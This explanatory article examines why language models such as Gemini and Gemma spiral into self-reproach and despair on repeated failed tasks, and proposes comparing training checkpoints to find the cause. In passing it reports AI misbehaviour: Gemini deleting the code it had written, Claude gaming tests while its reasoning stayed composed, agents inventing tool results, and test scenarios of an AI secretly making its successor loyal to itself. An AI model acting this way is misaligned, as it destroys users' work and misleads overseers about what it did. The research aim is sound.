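# Comparing training stages to explain emotional breakdowns in language models on failing tasks

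## Emotional breakdowns in language models and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant such as Google's Gemini is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When some of these assistants fail at the same task repeatedly, their output shifts from plain attempts at the problem to apologies and then self-reproach, and the worst runs end in panic, despair or gibberish. Such a run is an affective breakdown, or breakdown for short.

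Developers build an assistant in stages and can save a copy of the model at the end of each. Researchers with these copies can give each one the same failing task and see at which stage breakdowns appear or become more common. This is one of the few direct ways to find out where the behaviour comes from.

### What a breakdown looks like

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models puzzles and questions, then told each model, turn after turn, that its answer was wrong. The mildest responses were ordinary apologies. At the other extreme, Google's open-weights model Gemma 3 27B produced "I give up. Seriously. I AM FORGET NEVER. what am trying do doing!" and a long row of emojis. Two Gemini 2.5 models stayed grammatical but criticized themselves harshly. The paper's online summary quotes one of their responses: "My performance has been abysmal".

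Gemini users had been posting similar output since the summer of 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a June screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool that "can no longer be trusted", and reports that it then deleted all the code files it had created. Futurism quoted the same message and added that the user switched to encouraging prompts and was impressed with the results.

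The best-known case, which spread in August, shows how such a breakdown builds up. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* reports that a Reddit user left Gemini debugging a compiler in the code editor Cursor and walked away. After the first attempt, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. After four more, it wrote "I am defeated". It then made more than twenty further attempts, with comments such as "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report, Gemini apologised, predicted a complete mental breakdown and repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

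Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on 7 August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix. Windows Central (2025) reported that, according to a Google DeepMind spokesperson, the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and updates had already gone out. A looping bug would explain the 86 repetitions, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the comments grew steadily darker over the attempts before them. The traffic figure is also hard to interpret, since most traffic presumably doesn't come from debugging sessions that have failed twenty times, and the bug could be far more common in those sessions. The screenshots don't show how common it is there either, because people post the spectacular failures.

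Emotional breakdowns overlap with what *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls *meltdown*, the point at which an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) slides from coherent but wrong behaviour into looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. But an agent can melt down without using emotional language, and a model can berate itself while still working sensibly on the problem.

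Whether some runs count as breakdowns depends on where one sets the threshold. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run in which the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, left code comments such as "# This is getting desperate", and towards the end drafted and redrafted an apology.

### Why the cause matters

A model in this state may abandon the work or damage it, as the deleted files show. It may also cheat. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track emotion concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation during programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model gamed the tests more often. In some of those runs its written reasoning stayed composed, so a fix that only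 removes the unhappy words might leave the bad behavior in place.

The right fix depends on where a model got the habit of breaking down. If the model learned it from web text, developers could change the mix of text or train against the habit afterwards. If a reward during training produced it, developers would need to change that reward, and different stages of training use different rewards. Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's breakdowns in their own tests with a small amount of extra training, but they think changing the original training would be significantly better. They could not isolate what to change because they had no access to Google's intermediate copies of the model or the details of its later training.

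### How developers make an assistant

Those intermediate copies are called checkpoints, and each one saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training.

The first stage, pretraining, uses enormous quantities of text, including web pages, computer code, books and academic papers. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one public collection, Dolma, which holds three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3 percent of them from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective does not favour a helpful reply over a useless one, or composure over despair, so the model is trained to predict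 a despairing programmer's forum post in the same way as any other text.

A base model is a checkpoint from the end of this stage. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question or add five more, as a web page might. It has not been trained as an assistant, though in recent models this distinction is less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in making an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After the main pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the team added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in it to prepare the model for later training, so the final base model had already been trained on text somewhat like an assistant's.

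The stages after this are called post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text is now example conversations, and it learns to predict only the assistant's tokens. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe built on a public base model. Its SFT stage used about 9 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion contributed to training after the users' messages and the tools' output were masked. At this stage the model only imitates its examples, and does not yet receive a reward, which is a score for a good result. Several of the public datasets in the Amazon recipe contain responses that other models wrote, so a habit of apologising could pass from one developer's model to another's without anyone choosing it.

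An SFT checkpoint answers in the expected format and holds a conversation. If its training examples included tool use, it can also work as an agent. In the Rufus-Air mixture, long coding sessions with tools made up 6.1 percent of the examples but 19.7 percent of the tokens that counted.

Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons, in which a person or another model has judged which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, learns directly from pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict the judgements and then uses its scores as a reward. Both methods favour whatever the judges liked, including tone.

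The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual effect of this stage as reweighting behaviour the model can already produce, in areas such as style, safety and ranking. A checkpoint from this stage may therefore contain little more knowledge than the one before it and still sound quite different. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open model from another developer, reports that DPO raised the average length of a chat response from 253 tokens to 495 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

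Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The check may compare a final answer with the known one or run tests on code. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the coding model Mellum 2 chose RLVR because all their prompts could be checked unambiguously and they did not need a learned reward model, which might add noise. A pure correctness check ignores tone, so a distressed response with the right answer gets the same reward as a calm one. A checkpoint from this stage is typically better at mathematics and code.

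Agentic reinforcement learning extends the same idea to tasks with many steps. The model searches, edits files, runs commands and reads the results, and the reward depends on what it achieves. Chang and colleagues ran three such stages, for general tool use, coding and search. In most of their reinforcement learning stages, they dropped problems that the model never solved, because training on those teaches little. As a result, the model gets little practice with impossible tasks. A checkpoint saved after agentic training is the best equipped for a session like the one the Reddit user left running.

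The released assistant, after all of this, is the instruct model. Developers do not agree on the order of the stages, though:

| Model | Post-training stages, in order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, alignment to a charter | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, RLVR for reasoning and coding, reinforcement learning for instruction following, agentic reinforcement learning, RLHF | Chang and colleagues |
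| Mellum 2 | SFT, RLVR | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |

A jump in breakdowns at the last stage would suggest that correctness rewards were the cause in Olmo 3 and preference judgements in Rufus-Air. Comparisons across models therefore need to match checkpoints by what each stage trained rather than by its position in the sequence.

### The same failing task at every checkpoint

Breakdowns have three main possible explanations. The first is pretraining imitation, in which the model reproduces the way people, or machines in fiction, write when they fail. A PC Gamer writer suggested this, referring to programmers who express despair online. The second is apology training, in which preference tuning rewarded contrition, which then escalates when the model fails repeatedly. The third is persistence pressure, in which reinforcement learning rewarded finishing tasks but never stopping, so the model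 has not learned to stop calmly when a task is impossible. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

Explanations for emotional breakdowns place their origin at different stages of training, so comparing checkpoints from those stages can help distinguish between them. The researcher picks a task that every checkpoint will fail, preferably one with no solution, so that even the more capable checkpoints can't succeed. Each checkpoint attempts the task many times under the same conditions. If breakdowns are rare before a given stage and common after it, something in that stage either caused them or brought out an existing tendency.

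The second possibility complicates the comparison because each stage starts from the weights the last one left, so preference tuning might only amplify a tendency from pretraining. Most existing evidence is also coarser than this design because it compares only the base model and the instruct model, as Soligo and colleagues did when they traced Gemma's trouble to post-training. This comparison can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but it can't separate apology training from persistence pressure, because both happen after pretraining.

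The quantity to compare is the breakdown rate, which is the share of all runs that reach a stated threshold of breakdown under a stated protocol. Soligo and colleagues had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate each response from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, and counted scores of 5 or more as high. A second judge model re-scored 260 of the responses and came within one point of the first judge's score 78 percent of the time. The agreement is decent, but a one-point difference can still move a response across the threshold.

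The definition should include the protocol because it changes the result so much. Averaged over all the test conditions, 35 percent of Gemma 27B's responses scored 5 or more, but by the eighth turn of the longest conversations the figure was over 70 percent. The summary of *Gemma Needs Help* reports that frustration fell almost to zero when the user's rejections were replaced with a neutral "Ok", even on puzzles that had no solution. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a breakdown rate for Gemma is meaningful only if it comes with the number of turns, what the user wrote and what the model could see of its own earlier attempts.

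It also means these figures may not carry over to the cases that made the news. The Gemma conversations ran for three to eight turns, with a user rejecting each answer. In the compiler case the user was away, and the model presumably got a failing test or an error message after each attempt. A failed test may affect a model the way a user's "wrong" does, but we can't tell from a short chat.

Comparing breakdown rates between checkpoints also requires many runs. Distinguishing a rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, takes roughly 370 independent runs per checkpoint. That requires little compute for a short puzzle but a lot for an agent that may try the same thing 847 times.

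Researchers can compare breakdown rates between checkpoints without deciding whether language models feel anything, because a breakdown rate is the share of transcripts that reach a threshold on a scale. Soligo and colleagues say their evidence does not resolve whether the outputs reflect coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or statistical patterns learned from human writing. Anthropic likewise says its findings about internal emotion patterns do not show subjective experience.

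## What each explanation predicts at each training stage

Suppose a researcher has four checkpoints of one model: the base model and copies saved after SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think was trained in this order. Pretraining imitation, apology training and persistence pressure make different predictions about which checkpoint will first have a high breakdown rate and which stage will raise the rate most. None of these explanations is precise enough to predict actual percentages.

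### Pretraining imitation

People often write about their failures in forum posts, code comments and messages to colleagues, and they tend to sound more upset as the failures pile up. A model must learn this pattern to predict such text well. Post-training turns the model into an assistant but doesn't necessarily remove the pattern. When the assistant keeps failing, its context (the text it reads before producing the next token) starts to resemble what those people wrote, and the model continues with similarly upset text.

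If this is right, the base model should already break down at a noticeable rate when it continues a record of failure. SFT should lower that rate or leave it unchanged, since most example responses are calm. The later stages should not raise it much.

The model might also imitate machines. Web text includes fiction about computers that malfunction and, since the summer of 2025, posts about Gemini calling itself a disgrace, so a newer model could learn from such text how an AI behaves when it fails. A base model continuing a programmer's work log would be unlikely to imitate this behavior, because nothing in the log indicates that the writer is an AI. Breakdowns would then appear only after SFT, once the model writes as an AI assistant, even though it learned the behavior in pretraining.

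This fits a popular view of post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. What the model has read about AI systems could then strongly affect the Assistant but barely affect the other characters.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI has such an effect. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that cast it as an AI and offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. With most text about AI filtered out,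 the rate was 31 percent. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, at about 1 percent of the training text, raised the rate to 51 percent, and adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent.

These differences partly survived post-training. After the same SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose misaligned actions 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did so 9 percent of the time. But a model's rank at the base checkpoint did not predict its rank as an assistant. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour, the worst of the four before post-training, now chose misaligned actions 21 percent of the time, less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target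 in post-training.

These questions are only fairly distantly related to breakdowns. The four base models barely differed on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include neuroticism, probably the trait most relevant to breakdowns. Stories were also much less effective than documents that described AI behaviour directly, which is weak evidence against the idea that models pick up despair from fictional robots. Still, the result shows that pretraining text can change what a model does when it takes the role of an AI, and a test in which the base model continues a human's log could miss this effect entirely. A researcher can check for it by giving the base model the same record of failure twice, once attributed to a person and once to an AI assistant.

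Imitating people and imitating machines may not be entirely separate, though. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled. A coding assistant has a lot in common with a human programmer, so it might pick up frustration from stories about frustrated programmers.

Some evidence also suggests that later training can remove such effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on some of the same synthetic documents and then put through SFT and RLVR. The expected differences shrank but remained on the original multiple-choice questions. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, including impossible coding tasks. However, those tests measured cheating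 and similar misconduct rather than distress, and the documents were added only at the end of pretraining. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues more broadly that pretraining is a minority influence, since Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developer trained and not like an AI from science fiction. If so, a tendency that came from imitation should weaken as post-training goes on.

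### Apology training

Apology training starts with a judge who compares two responses to a user's complaint, one that apologises and tries again and one that just tries again. If judges prefer the apology often enough, preference tuning makes apologies more probable after any complaint. A single apology does no harm, but it stays in the context. After the next failure, the same words may seem inadequate, so the model apologises more strongly, and that becomes the new baseline. If the comparisons came mostly from short conversations, nothing in training would have taught the model when to stop escalating its apologies.

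The breakdown rate should therefore be low in the base model and perhaps slightly higher after SFT, whose examples may already contain some apologies. It should rise a lot during preference tuning and only a little more during reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

Good evidence supports the loop in the middle of this chain. Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier responses with a placeholder, so the model still saw each rejection but not its own replies. By the fifth turn, about 14 percent of its responses to impossible puzzles reached the high-frustration threshold, compared with about 80 percent in the full conversations. This result does not favour apology training over imitation, because a model that imitates people would also write more despairingly after its own despairing text.

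A better test is to compare how often the model breaks down when a user rejects its answer and when a test program prints an error. If apology training causes the breakdowns, they should be more common with the user, because apologies are addressed to someone. If the model is imitating programmers, the difference should be smaller, because programmers despair at error messages too.

### Persistence pressure

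The persistence pressure explanation predicts that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to keep trying. A coding agent typically gets a reward when the tests pass and none when they fail, whether it stopped after three attempts with a clear explanation or made forty. If developers also drop the problems the model never solves, as Amazon's team mostly did, it rarely meets a task on which stopping would be the right decision. When it later faces an impossible task, it continues, and its context fills up with failures.

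This explains the length of the runs but not the emotional language, because a correctness check doesn't score tone. The despair must have another source, such as imitation or learned apology, and persistence gives it more chances to appear.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If each attempt has the same chance h of tipping a calm run into a breakdown, a run of n attempts breaks down with probability

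1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h, the chance of a breakdown at each attempt, is 1 percent, a run of 5 attempts breaks down about 5 percent of the time and a run of 40 attempts about 33 percent. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise the breakdown rate more than sixfold by lengthening runs from 5 attempts to 40, without making the model more likely to break down at any given attempt. In practice h probably rises with repeated failures, which would make breakdowns in long runs even more common.

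If reinforcement learning causes breakdowns by making models more persistent, the breakdown rate should be low at the first three checkpoints and jump after reinforcement learning, especially agentic reinforcement learning. The jump should mostly disappear if every checkpoint has to make the same number of attempts. A jump that remains would mean that reinforcement learning changed something besides persistence.

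### The predictions side by side

The table assumes a failing task and a model that goes through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in that order. Imitation has two rows, one for imitating people and one for imitating machines, because they lead to different predictions for the base model.

| Explanation | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
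| Imitation of people | Noticeable when the text is a record of failure | Lower or unchanged | Little change | Little change for a fixed number of attempts |
| Imitation of machines | Low in a human's log, higher if the writer is an AI | Main rise | Little change or a fall | Little change or a fall |
| Apology training | Low | Low, or a small rise if the examples apologise | Main rise, mostly when a user complains | Little change |
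| Persistence pressure | Low | Low | Low | Main rise, which shrinks for a fixed number of attempts |

Real models may well show a mixture. For example, if breakdowns are already noticeable in the base model and become more common at preference tuning, that would suggest that the model learned the language through imitation and that apology training made it more common. The rates are easier to interpret if the researcher repeats the whole comparison while varying the conditions in the table: whether the writer is a human or an AI, whether a user or a test program reports the failure, and whether the number of attempts is free or fixed.

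### How much each stage contributes

Let B(s) be the breakdown rate after stage s, under one fixed protocol. The contribution of the stage is

C(s) = B(s) − B(s − 1),

where B(s − 1) is the rate at the checkpoint just before it. The contributions of all the post-training stages add up to the difference between the instruct model and the base model. That sum can hide a lot: a fall of 10 points at SFT and a rise of 10 points at preference tuning add up to zero.

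Even with every checkpoint available, the answer to "which stage matters most?" depends on the scale. Take one stage that raises the breakdown rate from 2 to 6 percent, which happen to be the rates Soligo and colleagues found for Gemma's base and instruct models in one of their tests, and another that raises it from 20 to 40 percent. In percentage points, the rise from 20 to 40 is much larger, at 20 points against 4. The odds ratio reverses the ranking. The odds of a breakdown are p/(1 − p), where p is the breakdown rate, and the odds ratio divides the odds after a stage by the odds before it:

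- from 2 to 6 percent: (0.06/0.94) / (0.02/0.98) ≈ 3.1
- from 20 to 40 percent: (0.40/0.60) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 2.7

Percentage points are the better measure of harm because they show how many more runs per hundred go wrong. The odds ratio is arguably better for finding causes, because the same change in a model's underlying tendency moves a rate near 50 percent by many more points than a rate near 2 percent. But the odds ratio is undefined when the starting rate is zero, which is common for calm models. It makes sense to report the rates along with both measures.

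A chance error in one checkpoint's score also shifts the estimated contributions of neighbouring stages in opposite directions. With 370 runs and a true rate of 6 percent, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. If the SFT checkpoint happens to score one point too high, the estimate for SFT will be one point too high and the estimate for preference tuning one point too low.

More runs reduce this error but don't remove the randomness in the training itself. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with three random seeds, which changed only details such as the order of the examples. Some of the cognitive biases they measured were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A released checkpoint comes from only one such training run, so a small contribution may be due to that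 particular run rather than the kind of training.

Some apparent contributions of a training stage come from the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) rather than the weights. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B Think gave its most common solution to puzzles with many solutions. The figure rose from 64 percent after SFT to 70 percent after DPO, but the two checkpoints have different default system prompts, and when the researchers used the same prompt for both, their tests no longer supported a difference. A default prompt that mentions helpfulness or care could plausibly affect apologies at least as much.

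The step from the base model to SFT is even harder to interpret, because part of what changes is that the model learns to answer at all, as *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes about its own comparison of training stages.

### From the onset of breakdowns to their cause

When the breakdown rate jumps at a training stage, that stage may have *introduced* the tendency to break down by teaching the model something new through its own data or rewards. It may instead have *amplified* a tendency the model already showed occasionally. Or it may have *released* a tendency the model had learned earlier but did not show under the test conditions, for instance because it had not yet taken the role of an assistant. All three can produce the same increase in the breakdown rate.

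Itzhak and colleagues found something close to release in their tests of cognitive biases. Several biases were near zero in the base models and strong after instruction tuning, their term for SFT. One of them, a tendency to let beliefs sway judgements of logical arguments, went from 0.00 to 0.53 in an early Olmo model, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, although the timing of onset alone would suggest that the instruction data was the cause. The same pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

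Even grouping by pretraining produced only loose clusters, with a score of 0.10, where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the instruction data but did not fully determine the outcome. Still, the experiment shows that a bias can first appear at one stage and be due more to an earlier one. The same design can be applied directly to breakdowns by giving Gemma's base model the post-training that keeps Olmo calm. If the model broke down, Gemma's pretraining would be the suspected cause. If it stayed calm, the likely cause would be Google's post-training.

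A training stage can also bring out a behavior that is rare in its own data. *The One-Word Census* asked versions of Olmo 3.1 32B to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The model began choosing it after SFT, even though the word is rare in Olmo's post-training data, and chose it less often after DPO and reinforcement learning. Finding few despairing responses in the SFT examples would therefore not rule out SFT as the cause of the breakdowns.

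Evidence from models' activations also makes release more plausible. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from Olmo 3 7B's activations within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still pushed it towards those traits. DPO weakened the effect the most, while RLVR changed little. The study did not cover despair, but *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can read emotion from a base model's activations as well as from an instruct model's. The internal representations behind a breakdown are probably there before any post-training, so a later stage is unlikely to introduce the whole behaviour.

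A researcher can test whether a later stage introduced the tendency or only released it by trying harder to bring it out at the earlier checkpoint, with a longer record of failures, a different role or a distressed opening for the model to continue. If this works, the later stage did not introduce the tendency. A commenter under the online summary by Soligo and colleagues suggested giving Gemma's base and instruct models the same frustrated context and comparing the full range of their outputs. If the outputs look alike, the breakdown may be a lapse into base-model behaviour, and if they differ, post-training probably shaped it.

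A tendency may also disappear and return. Suppose the breakdown rate is 10 percent in the base model, 1 percent after SFT and 10 percent after preference tuning. Preference tuning may have taught the model to despair again, or it may have undone what SFT suppressed. One check is to fine-tune the SFT checkpoint briefly on neutral, unrelated text. If breakdowns return without any preference data, SFT had only suppressed them. This is a realistic possibility, since Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models went back towards tendencies from pretraining when trained further. Repeating the preference tuning on a model that had never read despairing text would be more conclusive, but it requires a new pretraining run. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, for models far smaller than Gemma 27B.

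When breakdowns increase at SFT, they may come from the "teacher", the model that wrote the example responses. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on its SFT data sixteen times had begun to absorb "teacher-side noise", though this noise concerned reasoning with tools, not tone. If a teacher learned to grovel in its own preference tuning and passed this on, then apology training is the cause even though the new model's breakdowns begin at SFT. The first check is to give the teacher the same failing task. The second is to repeat SFT with the same prompts but responses from a different source.

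Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) made a swap of this kind for another purpose in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections by a well-behaved assistant into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. For SFT they used either responses in that assistant's voice or the original answers to the same prompts. The special pretraining helped less when the SFT responses did not match the character from pretraining, so neither stage alone accounts for the benefits.

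Breakdowns could depend on two stages together. For example, the breakdown rate might be 2 percent with neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning, 3 percent with preference tuning alone, 4 percent with reinforcement learning alone and 30 percent with both. We would expect this pattern if preference tuning made the model contrite and reinforcement learning produced the long runs in which contrition escalates. If reinforcement learning comes last, it adds 27 points and preference tuning adds 1. If preference tuning comes last, it adds 26 points and reinforcement learning adds 2. Comparing checkpoints from a single training sequence would therefore attribute nearly all of the increase to whichever stage came last. Training all four versions avoids this error.

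*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports a case in which the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the stage before it. The researchers started the same reinforcement learning after one, eight and sixteen passes through the SFT data. Training eventually collapsed when it started after one or sixteen passes, although the model had scored higher after sixteen passes than after eight.

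Even without such an interaction, it is hard to separate the effect of a stage's type from the effect of its position. In a standard pipeline, reinforcement learning comes after the model has learned to converse, apologise and perhaps use tools, so a jump in breakdowns at that point could be due to the reward or to the accumulated training. Comparing SFT and reinforcement learning from the same starting point removes this problem. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) did this with a small Qwen base model and found that reinforcement learning created few new internal features and mostly kept changing the relative importance of existing ones. If that result holds for larger models and longer training, a jump after reinforcement learning is more likely to be amplification or release.

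For breakdowns, the equivalent is to apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT or preference tuning first. If persistence alone can turn imitated despair into frequent breakdowns, the resulting model should have them. But *Many Solutions, One Answer* had to exclude the Olmo 3 7B base model and two checkpoints trained from it in this way because only 7 to 17 percent of their outputs were valid. Many responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Researchers studying breakdowns might mistake such output for incoherent despair when the model has simply never learned to finish an answer.

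A calm result would also be inconclusive. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that SFT moves a model's internal structures farther from the base model than reinforcement learning does, and that reinforcement learning that starts from an SFT checkpoint largely stays within the arrangement SFT created. The same rewards may therefore affect an assistant and a base model differently.

The remaining option is to compare pipelines that run the stages in a different order. Apertus 1.5, for example, had reinforcement learning before DPO, so if breakdowns rose at DPO in both Apertus 1.5 and Olmo 3, preference tuning would look responsible regardless of when it happened. But the two models also differ in their pretraining text, preference data and rewards, any of which could produce or mask a rise. The cleanest comparison would be for one developer to train the same base model with the same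 stages in both orders, using several random seeds for each.

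## How to give a base model the same failing task

All of these comparisons require a breakdown rate for the base model, which is the hardest checkpoint to test because it only continues text. Given an impossible puzzle, a wrong answer and a request to try again, it may write another attempt, but it may also write the user's next complaint, turn the exchange into a forum thread or start an unrelated document. In a coding session, it may stop calling tools and make up their output.

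If a base model leaves the task, the measured breakdown rate can be too low or too high. A model that drifts off after two turns appears calm because it is no longer failing at anything, while one that turns the session into a short story about a programmer's worst night appears distressed, regardless of what it would have written had it stayed on the task.

The text around a task can greatly change how a base model responds. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with and without a template, which is fixed wording that marks where the question ends and the answer begins. With a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, Llama and DeepSeek models more often answered the question instead of just continuing the text. But the same template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score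 on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2 percent with no template to 0.0 percent. A researcher who had tried only that template would have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

### Assistant text in pretraining corpora

The Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers pretrained them on questions joined to their answers. They call DeepSeek-V3-Base "nearly pure" because it had the lowest answering rate without a template. The Gemma study used a Qwen2.5 base model in its comparison, so that model may already have behaved somewhat like an assistant before post-training.

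Some assistant text gets into pretraining by accident because people post chatbot conversations online and web crawlers collect them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of such output.

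Developers also add such text on purpose. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of instruction data, among the midtraining sources for OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data and about 8.3 billion tokens of worked reasoning, which together make up 14 percent of the midtraining mix. The reasoning includes 246 million tokens from Gemini. This text probably contains little despair, but it shows the base model how Gemini writes while working on a problem.

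When a recent base model breaks down, it could be imitating another developer's assistant rather than people, because its training data may include text written by that assistant. Researchers can't undo that training in a finished model, but they can measure how assistant-like the model is by counting how many ordinary questions it answers without a chat template. A checkpoint from before midtraining, if available, should have been trained on much less assistant-written text.

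Even the layout of the prompt could matter. Ettinger and colleagues removed the special markers from the chat data in Olmo 3's midtraining and separated the messages with blank lines. A prompt with the same layout may make the model behave more like an assistant than one that labels each speaker.

### Continuing the same opening

The easiest way to test a base model is to write the opening of a response, called a prefill, and have every checkpoint continue it. A base model can continue a half-finished response without having been trained as an assistant, so it is less likely to drift off task in the first few sentences.

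Soligo and colleagues made their prefills from 20 responses in which Gemma's instruct model had reached the high-frustration threshold. Ten came from impossible number puzzles and ten from text questions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked where emotional language first appeared in each response, and the researchers cut all 20 responses at that point. They also made neutral openings by cutting the puzzle responses after 20 tokens. Claude then paraphrased every opening to remove Gemma's style while keeping the meaning and level of emotion. The base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations per opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

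A neutral opening tests whether a checkpoint introduces distress, and an emotional one tests whether it continues existing distress. The rates of 2 and 6 percent for Gemma's base and instruct models come from the neutral openings. The researchers also cut some extremely distressed responses 200 tokens before the end to test whether a checkpoint can recover.

Fifty continuations of one opening are not fifty independent observations, because some openings invite despair more than others. With k openings, m continuations of each and a correlation of ρ between continuations of the same opening, the effective number of observations is

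km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The neutral condition had 10 openings and 500 continuations per model. If ρ were 0.1, those 500 continuations would be equivalent to about 85 independent runs, and distinguishing 2 percent from 6 takes about 370. Even unlimited continuations of the same ten openings would be equivalent to only 100 independent runs, so it is better to write more openings.

The openings also came from runs in which Gemma broke down, and other models might never reach such a point on their own. Paraphrasing removes Gemma's wording but does not correct for this selection, and it may add some of Claude's style. Including openings from several models and from human work logs would help.

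An opening also affects who seems to be writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible writers. In simplified form,

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z), summed over z,

where c is the text so far, u is the next utterance and z is the state of the writer, including emotions. If this is right, a base model's breakdown rate is an average over the people who might have written the opening. The same weights could give a low rate on a tidy engineering log and a high one on a late-night forum post.

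Steering the base model towards an assistant may also fail to make it write as an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the activations of instruct models that tracks their assistant character, and steered the matching base models along it. The base models tended to continue prefills as helpful humans. The association with being an AI seems to come from post-training. A base model in the assistant's role may therefore still write about failure as a human professional would.

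### From one turn to a whole run

A prefill test measures how likely a checkpoint is to break down from a fixed context. In a real session, each checkpoint generates its own context, which can change the result.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) showed this for ordinary mistakes. Models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running sum over many turns. The researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason before answering. The experiment measured accuracy, not tone, but Gemma also became much calmer when researchers hid its earlier replies.

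Let hₜ be the onset rate at turn t. This is the share of runs still calm before turn t that break down at that turn, given the histories those runs have produced so far. The probability of onset by turn T is

P(onset by T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

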